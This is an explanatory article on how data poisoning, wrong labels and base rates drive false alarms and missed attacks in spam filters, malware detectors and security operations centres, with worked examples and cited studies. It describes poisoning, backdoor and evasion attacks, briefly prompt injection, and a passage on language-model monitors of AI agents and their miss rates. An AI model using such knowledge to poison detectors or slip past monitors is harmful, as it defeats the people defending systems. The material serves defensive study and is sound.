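# Data poisoning, flawed training data and false positives in security tools

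## How security tools learn from data and where bad data enters

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Security software is one of its oldest targets. Spam filters, malware detectors, intrusion detection systems (programs that watch a network for break-ins) and tools that sort alerts for human investigators all learn from files, messages and traffic. Much of this data comes from outsiders, including some of the people the software is meant to stop. Training data can also be flawed without any attacker involved. People and programs attach wrong labels, collections leave out whole kinds of harmless software, and older examples stop resembling current ones. Bad data can cause a security tool to raise more false alarms or to miss attacks, depending on which data is wrong and where it got in.

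### From examples to alerts

A detector is a program that decides whether a file, message, connection or event is malicious. In the simplest detectors, experts write the rules by hand. One such rule is an antivirus signature, a sequence of bytes that occurs in known malware. Any file containing that sequence triggers an alert. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes signature and pattern matching as still the foundation of antivirus products, because it is efficient, mature and rarely flags harmless files. It works poorly against new threats, however. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave this weakness as the reason researchers had begun to use machine learning in intrusion detection.

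A supervised detector replaces the expert's rules with examples. Each training example $x_i$ (a file, say, reduced to a list of measurements called features) comes with a label $y_i$, here "malicious" or "benign". A learning algorithm then searches a family $F$ of possible functions for the one whose answers differ least from the labels. Barreno and colleagues write this as

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

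where the loss $\ell$ is zero when the function reproduces the label and positive when it does not. Every example adds to this sum, and nothing in it records who supplied the example or whether the label is true. Minimising it also helps with tomorrow's files only if they come from the same distribution as the training set, an assumption known as stationarity.

A trained detector usually outputs a score. For example, a simple spam filter might compare how often a word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, using a training set of 1,000 messages of each kind. If "prize" appears in 200 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones, it is 20 times as common in spam. If "meeting" appears in 20 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, its ratio is 0.2. For a new message containing both words, a naive Bayesian filter (naive because it treats words as independent) multiplies the ratios: 20 ×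 0.2 = 4. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to begin with, the score is 4/(4 + 1), an 80% probability of spam. A detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a set threshold, so this filter would block the message at a threshold of 70% but deliver it at 90%.

Every decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is malicious** | True positive | False negative (missed attack) |
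| **Item is harmless** | False positive (false alarm) | True negative |

The detection rate is the share of all malicious items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless items that it flags. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, also depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Raising the threshold never increases either rate, so it can reduce false alarms but can also cause more missed attacks, and lowering it can do the reverse. Bad training data changes the scores, so it can increase false alarms and missed attacks at the same time.

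An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It builds a model of normal behaviour from a period of activity assumed to be ordinary, then scores each new event by its distance from that model. It can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless changes, such as a new backup schedule. If an intruder is already active during the training period, the detector learns the intrusion as part of normal behaviour.

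### One malware detector, from collection to retraining

A company building a supervised malware detector for Windows programs first needs files to train it on. A convenient source is VirusTotal, a service that scans each uploaded file with many antivirus engines and reports their verdicts. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary users can upload files there, while privileged users and subscribers to the service's data feed can retrieve the analysed samples and reports. Anyone can therefore upload a file that may end up in a training dataset. The collection can also be skewed by accident, because people tend to upload files that worry them and may never upload something like an in-house accounting program.

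The company then has to label the files. Having analysts examine every file in a large collection would cost too much, so it uses the engines' verdicts, for instance by labeling a file malicious when more than a set number of engines flag it. Verdicts differ between engines, and vendors revise them as they learn more, so a file's label can depend on the cutoff and the day of the query. If a signature wrongly flags a harmless installer, that error can enter the training set. Uploaders can also influence the labels. Yang and colleagues found that small changes to a file's bytes can flip the verdicts while barely altering the features that a learned detector computes.

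The company may avoid this work by using a public dataset, to which only the maintainers write directly. This offers limited protection because the labels often have the same origin. According to Yang and colleagues, EMBER, a widely used dataset, takes its labels from VirusTotal results, and the Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge takes its labels from a single vendor. BODMAS gets most of its family labels (which strain of malware a file belongs to) from several vendors' verdicts, and SOREL-20M combines multiple security sources. An engine's error can therefore reach detectors whose builders never queried that engine, and agreement between two such datasets is weak evidence that either is right.

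Once the detector is on customers' machines, it starts sending data back to the vendor. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, includes this return flow in its general architecture of an AI system, with operational data used for continuous or periodic further training. For a malware detector, this data includes telemetry, the records of which programs ran and what they did. Anyone who controls a machine with the product on it can shape those records, including an attacker who has bought a licence or taken over a customer's computer. Even without an attacker, a sensor may drop events, or one large customer's software may dominate the data.

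Users contribute by reporting misses and false alarms, and they click the wrong button. But a perfectly correct report can also do damage. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, cites a claim by Postini, a seller of spam filtering, about spam padded with innocent words: when a user reports such a message as spam, the filter learns to associate the innocent words with spam and may later block honest mail. (Postini's own product was not Bayesian, as he notes, so it had a reason to talk up the danger.)

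The last source is the security operations centre, or SOC, the team that receives and investigates an organisation's alerts. When an analyst closes an alert as real or false, that verdict can become a label. An outsider cannot enter labels directly but can try to make an intrusion look like routine administration. Haste is a more common problem, since an analyst may close an alert as false because the queue is long. An analyst may also close an alert as false because the activity matched the rule but was legitimate in that case. A "benign" label on that pattern may be wrong at another company.

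All of this goes into the next version of the detector. Retraining keeps the detector up to date, but it also lets an attacker influence it after release. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three documented real-world incidents, involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal. In each case the attackers prepared their material after an initial release and counted on continuous updating. The taxonomy also describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. That caution applies more to a model trained once on a private collection than to a detector trained on a collection open to anyone's uploads. Barreno and colleagues had already warned that continuous training gives an adversary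 the chance to shape each change in a model, and that gradual manipulation may be hard to notice.

### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

The toy spam filter can illustrate poisoning. A spammer sends 500 extra messages that contain "meeting" but not "prize". The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam, so every label in the training set is true, and retrains the filter. "Meeting" now occurs in 520 of 1,500 spam messages, about 35%, against 10% of legitimate ones. With even starting odds, a colleague's note in which "meeting" is the only word the filter knows used to score 17%. It now scores 78%, so a filter with a 70% threshold blocks it.

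Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, while in model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input, for example by rewriting a malicious file until its score drops below the threshold. This gets only that file past the detector, whereas successful poisoning changes how the detector treats files the attacker may never touch.

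Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive instructions and data as a single sequence of text. When an application adds an email or a web page to its developer's prompt, an attacker who has hidden instructions in the added text can get the model to follow them. The attack involves no training, and its effect does not by itself persist once that text is no longer in the model's input.

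A message sent to evade a filter can later poison it. For example, spam may be padded with innocent text to get past the filter. If the filter's owner later trains on that message, it may have a poisoning effect that the sender never planned.

### What an attacker wants, controls and knows

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the property they violate. An availability attack by poisoning is meant to cause so many errors of all kinds that the model is not worth running. An integrity attack causes specific errors chosen by the attacker. In its targeted form, it changes the model's answer for a few items, such as one ransomware program. In its backdoor form, it trains the model to misclassify inputs only when they contain a pattern the attacker chose, so that any malware with the pattern passes as benign. The remaining class, privacy attacks, extracts information about the training data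 or the model and has little to do with a detector's errors.

False positives are hard to classify in this scheme. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an integrity attack as one that leads to false negatives, and an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable, even if only for one person or service. Under these definitions, getting a detector to flag one firm's harmless software, which is called defamation, is a targeted availability attack. Under NIST's, it is targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity attack, because integrity covers any prediction that serves the attacker's objective. Readers who assume that an integrity attack is always an attack that causes false negatives will misunderstand papers that follow NIST.

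Kiribuchi and colleagues object instead that NIST's classes overlap, because model poisoning alone appears under three separate identifiers. They classify attacks by technique and combine five of NIST's entries into one for data poisoning. This is tidier, but it hides the difference between general damage to a model and a specific error chosen by the attacker, which matters to anyone predicting whether alerts will go up or down.

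What an attacker can do depends on what he can access. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, of which data poisoning always requires control over part of the training data. The attacker may or may not also control the labels. If he can add examples but not choose their labels, he is limited to clean-label poisoning. NIST's example is malware classification, where the attacker submits the file and antivirus signatures supply the label. He can partly get around this limit, because changing bytes in a file can flip antivirus verdicts. A backdoor also requires control over later inputs, since the attacker has to put the pattern into the malware he wants to get through. The other three capabilities are control of the model's parameters, control of the source code, and query access, which lets the attacker send items to the finished model and read its answers.

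An attacker's knowledge of a system can vary independently of their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most query it. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when an attacker knows which features a malware detector uses but has never seen its training set. Vassilev and colleagues describe white-box attacks as mainly a way to test a system against the worst case, so a high success rate in such a test is a poor predictor of what an outsider who can only upload files could do.

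### From spam filters to support vector machines

Early demonstrations targeted spam filters. At the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian mail filter. The first padded a short spam with random words. It failed, with only 0.04% of the modified messages getting through. The second used feedback. He sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with random words and a web bug (a remote image whose download reveals that the message has arrived), and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words that had succeeded. This gave him a small set of words that could carry spam past the first filter. The attack became known as "Bayesian poisoning", but it exploited what the filter had already learned, so in NIST's terms it appears to be evasion. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed suspicious traffic with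 fake regularities to Polygraph, a program that generates signatures for computer worms. Graham-Cumming's own review includes a possible earlier case, a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam from which a filter learned. Also in 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified such attacks as causative (altering training) or exploratory (probing a learner without altering it), and as targeted or indiscriminate.

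*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, and the paper showed that an attacker can partly predict how a malicious training point will shift that boundary. The attack uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the point a step in the direction that increases the classifier's error. According to a later survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single such point was enough to do considerable damage, and the error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, rose to between 15% and 20%. The survey adds that the attack is white-box, meaning that it requires full knowledge of the learning algorithm and its training data.

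## Why rare attacks make most alerts false

The attack by Biggio and colleagues made a digit classifier err so often that any user would notice. An increase in the error rate thousands of times smaller can make most of a security tool's alerts false. Almost everything the tool examines is harmless, so even a tiny error rate on harmless items can produce more alerts than all the attacks together.

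### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector examines $N$ items, of which a share $\pi$ (the base rate) are malicious. With a detection rate $d$ it raises $\pi d N$ true alerts, and with a false-positive rate $f$ it raises $(1-\pi) f N$ false ones. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

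Bayes' theorem turns the probability of an alert given an attack, which a test can measure, into the probability of an attack given an alert, which an analyst wants to know. People who confuse the two usually forget the base rate, so the mistake is called the "base-rate fallacy". *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

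Axelsson then applied the formula to a hypothetical site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer. The site's computers write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries about what users and programs did) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, so 20 records a day belong to intrusions. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 flags about 10 harmless records a day. If it also catches every intrusive record, 20 of its 30 alerts are real, a precision of about 67% (Axelsson gives 66%). With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 14 of 24 alerts are real, or about 58%.

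Now suppose that bad training data raises the false-positive rate to 3 in 100,000 and leaves detection at 70%. The detector still passes 99.997% of harmless records, but it flags 30 of them a day, and precision falls to 14 in 44, or about 32%. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 100% detection | Precision at 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
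| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

For a fixed base rate, precision depends only on the ratio $d/f$. Tripling the false-positive rate therefore lowers precision as much as cutting detection from 70% to about 23%. Bad data that makes a detector miss attacks can thus make a larger share of its alerts false without adding any false alarms. But the false-positive rate can vary far more than the detection rate. In Axelsson's example, raising detection from 70% to 100% adds only about 8 percentage points of precision, while false-positive rates can differ between detectors by a factor of a thousand. He therefore concluded that the false-positive rate is the factor that limits a detector's usefulness.

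Damage on this scale is hard to see before release. On a test set of 100,000 harmless records, the original detector would raise an average of one false alarm, and the damaged detector would raise three. If the errors are independent, the damaged detector has about a 20% chance of raising no more than one. The problem is even harder to see on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records. A detector that catches 70% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of 99.9% on that test set, but 1.4% at Axelsson's site.

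Axelsson compared his requirements with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between 10 and 1,000 times too high, so at his site between one alert in 10 and one in 1,000 would have been real. A few came close to the required rate, including the best signature-based system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. He suspected that this evaluation understated false alarms, because the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic.

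His inputs were assumptions, as he acknowledged. A false-positive rate also means little without its unit. If the site groups its records into 100,000 events of 10 records each, a rate of 1 in 1,000 events produces 100 false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 if the same rate applies to individual records. With only two intrusions a day, precision is still about 2%.

### What set off the alerts at one operations centre

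Field data on this question is scarce because companies rarely share their alerts. The most detailed measurement comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a separate study from *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, whose first author is also called Yang. The researchers worked with the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois to analyse 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. Pre-defined rules produced these alerts, not a trained model. The SOC received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and between 24,000 and 25,000 a day from December 2020. By then, it was automatically blocking the addresses behind certain alerts.

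For the 14.4 million alerts of the later period, the researchers worked out what had set them off:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation in that organisation. Two of the SOC's analysts helped the researchers write rules for recognising benign triggers. The failed attempts are the alerts that automatic blocking had handled, excluding benign triggers. The researchers counted only clear cases, so both shares are lower bounds.

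The 0.01% figure is based on only three attacks, and one of them, the takeover of a database server in November 2021, accounts for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without that attack, the share would be about one in a million. Because the figure is a share of alerts, it corresponds to precision, not to the base rate in Axelsson's formula. It also covers only successful attacks, whereas Axelsson counted attempts. If failed attempts are included, at least 27% of all alerts were about real attacks. Axelsson's assumption of two attempts a day would not fit this network, where blocked attempts alone caused about 6,800 alerts a day.

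Even with so many alerts, the SOC's network monitoring missed attacks. Eleven attacks succeeded during the four years, and network alerts could not have revealed four of them. Those four involved compromised user accounts, and the SOC learned of them from users or other sources. No alert fired during the break-in to the database server. The first came at 03:44, when the server began scanning outside machines. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11, on a day when the SOC received 17,839 alerts.

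The centre keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, so legitimate and hostile connections can come from anywhere. A company behind a strict firewall would probably see a different mix. The data also leaves out alerts from software on individual computers.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, shows a similar imbalance at a commercial SOC. It analysed about 30 million alerts from two of the SOC's customers, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. Over 390 days the SOC reported 42 incidents, or roughly one for every 700,000 alerts. The SOC reports an incident only when at least one step of an attack appears to have succeeded, so failed attacks again count as noise. The 30 million also include alerts from rules that the SOC had switched off for being too noisy, so its analysts faced fewer.

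The noise had much to do with how people had written the rules, which does not involve training data. A minority of rules produced most of the alerts. Rules caused significantly more unnecessary work if they relied on indirect signs of an attack, did not limit repeated alerts, or did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. So did rules written to catch more variants by matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour.

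### Benign triggers and the blame on bad data

The term "benign trigger" comes from an analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent reported finding one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 in every 200.

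The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from benign triggers. One example of a benign trigger came from a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, which produces many alerts because many companies knowingly keep old versions for legacy systems. By the usual definition these alerts are false positives because the activity is harmless, even though the rule correctly detected the old version. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of what analysts called false positives, but their sample was small and mostly British, and they recruited through their own contacts. The distinction may also explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem.

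The count from the supercomputing centre fits this account. Outside security firms working with the SOC caused 2.7 million of the 7.1 million benign triggers, mostly by checking for a serious flaw in the logging software Log4j in early 2022. Another 1.4 million came from a rule meant to catch hijacked machines, which fired when joint projects hosted websites under outside domain names. About 2.6 million, more than a third, were mostly reports of failures in the monitoring tool's own logging, not of possible attacks. If the other categories are accurate, any alerts that fired by mistake are among the 24% of all alerts with no known cause. The share of mistaken alerts is probably smaller than 24%, because Yang and colleagues expect that group to include attack attempts and more benign triggers.

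Written rules produced most of the alerts in these SOCs, and only two of Alahmadi and colleagues' 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. This is evidence against the claim that bad training data causes most false alarms. Cleaning training data cannot stop alerts from written rules, which are not trained on data. A list of authorised scanners or an inventory of old systems would help more. The SOC can also add an exception to a rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats this as a permanent change to the rule itself, unlike sorting alerts.

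Learned detectors may make a different mix of errors, but a recent test at Uber does not settle the question. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to monitor AI agents on the company's computers. In a test on 260 harmless tasks and 42 malicious ones, derived from company records, the system flagged none of the harmless tasks and caught 67% of the attacks. Competing systems flagged up to 40 of the harmless tasks. These counts do not show whether bad training data caused any of the mistakes, and 260 harmless tasks are too few to measure a low false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 100 would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 260. Uber's system processes 10,000 or more agent sessions a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 would produce about 100 false alarms daily.

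Benign triggers can also become a training-data problem. Suppose an alert log contains 1,000 identical-looking network scans, 990 by the company's own security team and 10 by an intruder, and a model's only input is the traffic. If its builders label every scan malicious because the rule matched, the model learns to flag them all, and 99% of those alerts will be false. If they use the analysts' verdicts instead, the model learns that only 1% of such scans are malicious, so at any ordinary threshold it flags none of them, not even the intruder's. Those verdicts also become label noise if the model is used at a company that never authorised such scans.

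Yang and colleagues make the same point about failed attacks, which look malicious but need no response. Builders can remove both kinds of alert before training, but they would then have to remove them in live operation too. Identifying them took the supercomputing centre a lot of manual work. A model could separate the scans in the example if its input also included who ran each one.

The search for that local information is difficult to automate. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario and let them search the surrounding logs. Each of five common approaches missed at least 40% of the attack-related alerts. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if finding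 nothing showed that an alert was harmless. The researchers' own system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. These are benchmark results from a single scenario, not evidence from a working SOC. Still, alerts wrongly dismissed in this way could later enter a training set labeled "benign".

### What false alarms do to analysts

Alert fatigue is the decline in an analyst's attention and judgement when faced with a long stream of mostly unimportant alerts. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. They define fatigue as setting in when any of these exceeds what a particular SOC can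 tolerate.

The first quantity depends partly on staff capacity. At the supercomputing centre, automatic blocking still left about 13,800 alerts a day for a nine-person SOC. If all nine spent eight hours every day only on alerts, each alert would get about 19 seconds. No SOC works this way, so analysts have to group alerts, skip some or rely on the tool's severity score.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. In 2000, Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security analyst can tolerate. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. *Cry Wolf* (2020) still found few quantitative experiments on security analysts. It cites research in which rare real events and frequent false alarms lowered human operators' performance,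 and it introduces a platform and a set of real alerts for testing this in security work. It also states that the "false alarm rate" of intrusion detection systems is often above 95%. This apparently means the share of alerts that are false, since a false-positive rate of 95% would mean flagging nearly all harmless traffic.

Better experiments would measure separately whether analysts notice an attack and how well they investigate it. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposed injecting artificial attacks into a SOC and comparing two set-ups that differ only in how many irrelevant alerts they show. It predicted that fewer irrelevant alerts would help analysts identify attacks but would not significantly affect how well they investigated them. If that is right, false alarms do harm mainly by hiding real alerts, and better investigation tools alone would not solve the problem.

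Evidence from real SOCs comes mostly from analysts' reports about themselves. Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues said they lost trust in tools whose alerts came without an explanation. The researchers also cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool caught the malware, and a team in Bangalore alerted staff in Minneapolis, who took no action. Distrust after many false alarms is a plausible explanation, but a single case cannot establish it. Delays are just as hard to interpret. The analyst responded more than three hours after the first alert about the hijacked database server, but this was in the middle of the night, when fewer people were on duty.

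Industry reports make stronger claims. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they describe high alert volumes, widespread false positives and growing backlogs. Such reports can show that customers feel overloaded, but this does not show how many attacks they missed, and companies that sell security products have an interest in that finding. Some published figures do not measure false alarms. For example, IBM's 2024 estimate that a data breach costs $4.88 million on average does not show how much of that cost came from alerts that analysts ignored.

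## What wrong labels do to a detector

Wrong labels in a training set can raise a detector's false-positive rate slightly, and in Axelsson's example a rise that small nearly halved precision. They can also lower the rate and let more attacks through. The outcome depends mainly on which items are mislabeled and how the detector's owner sets the threshold.

### Errors that depend only on the true class

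In the simplest model of label noise, every harmless item has the same chance $a$ of carrying the label "malicious", and every malicious item has the same chance $b$ of carrying the label "benign". Nothing else about the item matters. Let $p$ be the true probability that an item with certain features is malicious. Items with those features then carry the label "malicious" with probability

$$\tilde{p} = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

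A model with unlimited data learns $\tilde{p}$, because it never sees the true classes. If it alerts when $\tilde{p}$ exceeds a threshold $t$, it is really alerting when

$$p > \frac{t-a}{1-a-b}$$

This holds as long as $a + b$ is less than 1. At 1 the labels contain no information, and above 1 the model ranks items backwards. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved the formula for $t = 0.5$.

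For example, suppose a training set contains 1,000 files of kind A, of which 400 are malicious, and 1,000 files of kind B, of which 600 are malicious. The features do not separate the files within a kind any further, so the detector has to flag all of them or none. With correct labels and a threshold of 0.5, it flags kind B only. That costs 400 false alarms (the harmless files of kind B) and 400 misses (the malicious files of kind A). Now 20% of the labels in one or both classes are wrong:

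| $a$ | $b$ | Effective threshold | Learned score, kind A | Learned score, kind B | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 400 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.375 | 52% | 68% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 32% | 48% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 400 | 400 |

Benign files labelled malicious raise both the false-positive rate and the detection rate, as a lower threshold would. Malicious files labelled benign lower both rates. If both classes are mislabelled equally, their scores move closer together but neither crosses 0.5, so no decision changes.

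*ADAPT* (2025), a malware detector that assigns some of its own training labels, requires very high confidence to label a file benign, because training on malware labelled benign would make it miss more malware. It requires less confidence to label a file malicious, so it mislabels more harmless files.

Noise of this simple kind is also reversible. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 restores the original decisions in the second row of the table, and lowering it to 0.4 restores them in the third. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that the noisy probability always rises with the true one, so the noise changes the right threshold but not the ranking of items from least to most suspicious. To find the new threshold, the owner generally needs to know or estimate the noise rates. Neural networks can behave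 similarly. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) found that its networks lost accuracy when the experimenters ignored the shift in the threshold, and that correcting the threshold compensated for it.

### Why balanced noise still does harm

The reassuring result in the last row of the table depends on a threshold of 0.5. A security tool that examines mostly harmless items usually needs a stricter one. Suppose 5% of the labels in each class are wrong and the detector alerts above 0.9. The effective threshold is (0.9 − 0.05)/0.9, or about 0.94. At 10% noise in each class it reaches 1, and the detector never alerts, because even a certainly malicious file scores only 0.9. Balanced noise therefore reduces false alarms and causes more misses at a strict threshold. At a threshold below 0.5, it causes more false alarms and reduces misses. *Cost Sensitive Learning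 in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) handles this case by re-sampling the noisy data according to how harmful each kind of error is, which makes 0.5 the right threshold again.

Real training sets are also finite, so most of the labels for a rare kind of file can be wrong by chance. If a detector has seen five harmless files of a rare kind and each had a 20% chance of a wrong label, there is about a 6% chance that at least three are labelled malicious. A detector that follows the majority would then flag every file of that kind. With a hundred examples, the chance is negligible. Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026), in *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, make the same argument about new attacks, for which a defender may have only a handful of labelled examples. Those labels often come from heuristic rules or automated scripts, so they are also more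 likely to be wrong than the labels in a carefully built base collection.

Rare attacks make the shortage worse. If 1,000 of a million training files are malicious and 1% of the harmless ones are labelled "malicious", then 9,990 files are mislabelled and 91% of all "malicious" labels are wrong. The formula still moves a threshold of 0.5 only to 0.495, so the errors would hardly affect a model with unlimited data. A real model has to learn from limited data, in which only 1,000 of the nearly 11,000 files labelled "malicious" are true examples. Menon and colleagues derive an upper bound on the damage from imperfect learning that contains the factor $1/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of "malicious" labels that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of "benign" labels that are wrong. In this example the factor is 11. The bound doesn't predict the actual damage, but it explains why two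 noise figures that both sound small can describe very different problems. Here, 1% of the harmless files is almost a hundred times as many files as 1% of those labelled "malicious".

Flexible models can also memorise individual errors. If the training set labels a harmless installer as malicious, a model with enough capacity can learn to flag that specific installer and then flag next month's nearly identical version too. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) compared two malware detectors and concluded that the more complex one was more vulnerable to label noise, which is consistent with its greater capacity to overfit.

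But the assumption most likely to fail is that every item in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled. Suppose one packaging tool produced 2% of the harmless files in a training set, no malware uses it, and a faulty antivirus signature caused 60% of those files to be labelled malicious. Only 1.2% of all harmless files are then mislabelled. If these errors were spread evenly, they would move the effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.494. Because they are concentrated in one recognisable kind of file, the detector learns that such files are 60% likely to be malicious and flags all of them. The false-positive rate rises by up to 2 percentage points, 2,000 times the rate of 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson's site needed. Raising the threshold above 0.6 would stop these false positives but would also let through real malware with scores between 0.5 and 0.6.

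*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reaches a more general version of this conclusion, that the damage depends on where among the possible feature values the wrong labels lie. *Low-Quality Training Data Only?* (2023) tested it on encrypted network traffic. The researchers labelled a chosen type of malicious traffic as normal, to imitate an administrator who fails to recognise it. In one dataset the types were programs that hide data in domain-name lookups, and in the other they included adware and ransomware. Most of the existing methods they compared did worse with these labels than when the researchers mislabelled traffic at random. The scores were F1, which combines precision and the detection rate, so they do not separate false alarms from misses, though labelling attacks as normal should mostly cause misses.

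### Comparing detectors at the same detection rate

Suppose a detector trained on clean labels catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and one trained on noisy labels catches 95% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The noisy labels may have made the second detector worse at ranking attacks above harmless activity, or they may only have shifted its effective threshold. A fair test adjusts the second detector's threshold until it also catches 90%, then compares false-positive rates. If the second detector's rate is still higher, the noise has damaged its ranking. Under the simple noise model with unlimited data, the difference would disappear. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper from gamma-ray astronomy, states that the clean and noisy classifiers then have the same ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive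 rate at every threshold.

Owners often adjust a detector's threshold, usually to reach a chosen false-positive rate. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes this as the normal practice for malware detectors and gives 0.1% as an example target. If the owner measures that rate on correctly labelled files, noise in the training labels leads to missed malware rather than extra false alarms. The common claim that worse labels mean more false positives is therefore wrong for any detector whose owner holds the false-positive rate constant.

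However, raising the threshold cannot remove every kind of false alarm. The same paper describes 58 harmless documents that several successive versions of a commercial detector had flagged. The documents contained large, complicated macros (small programs embedded in office files), and their scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%. Raising the threshold enough to clear them all would have meant classifying almost every file as benign.

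Tuning also goes wrong when the validation files have wrong labels of their own. If a share $\beta$ of the files labelled benign is really malicious, a detector with false-positive rate $f$ and detection rate $d$ appears to have a false-positive rate of

$$(1-\beta)\,f + \beta\,d$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1%, a detector that catches 70% of malware and flags 0.1% of harmless files appears to flag 0.17% of harmless files. An owner aiming for 0.1% would raise the threshold and miss more malware, to remove apparent false alarms that were correct detections. Conversely, if 10% of the files labelled malicious are harmless, an owner who insists on a measured detection rate of 90% has to catch practically every real malicious file, which causes more false alarms.

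### Antivirus verdicts

*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that nearly 300,000 new Android malware samples appear each month and that one analyst can review about 80 a day. At that rate, reviewing them all would take roughly 180 full-time analysts. People who build detectors therefore rely on VirusTotal verdicts, and have to choose how many antivirus engines must flag a sample before they label it malware.

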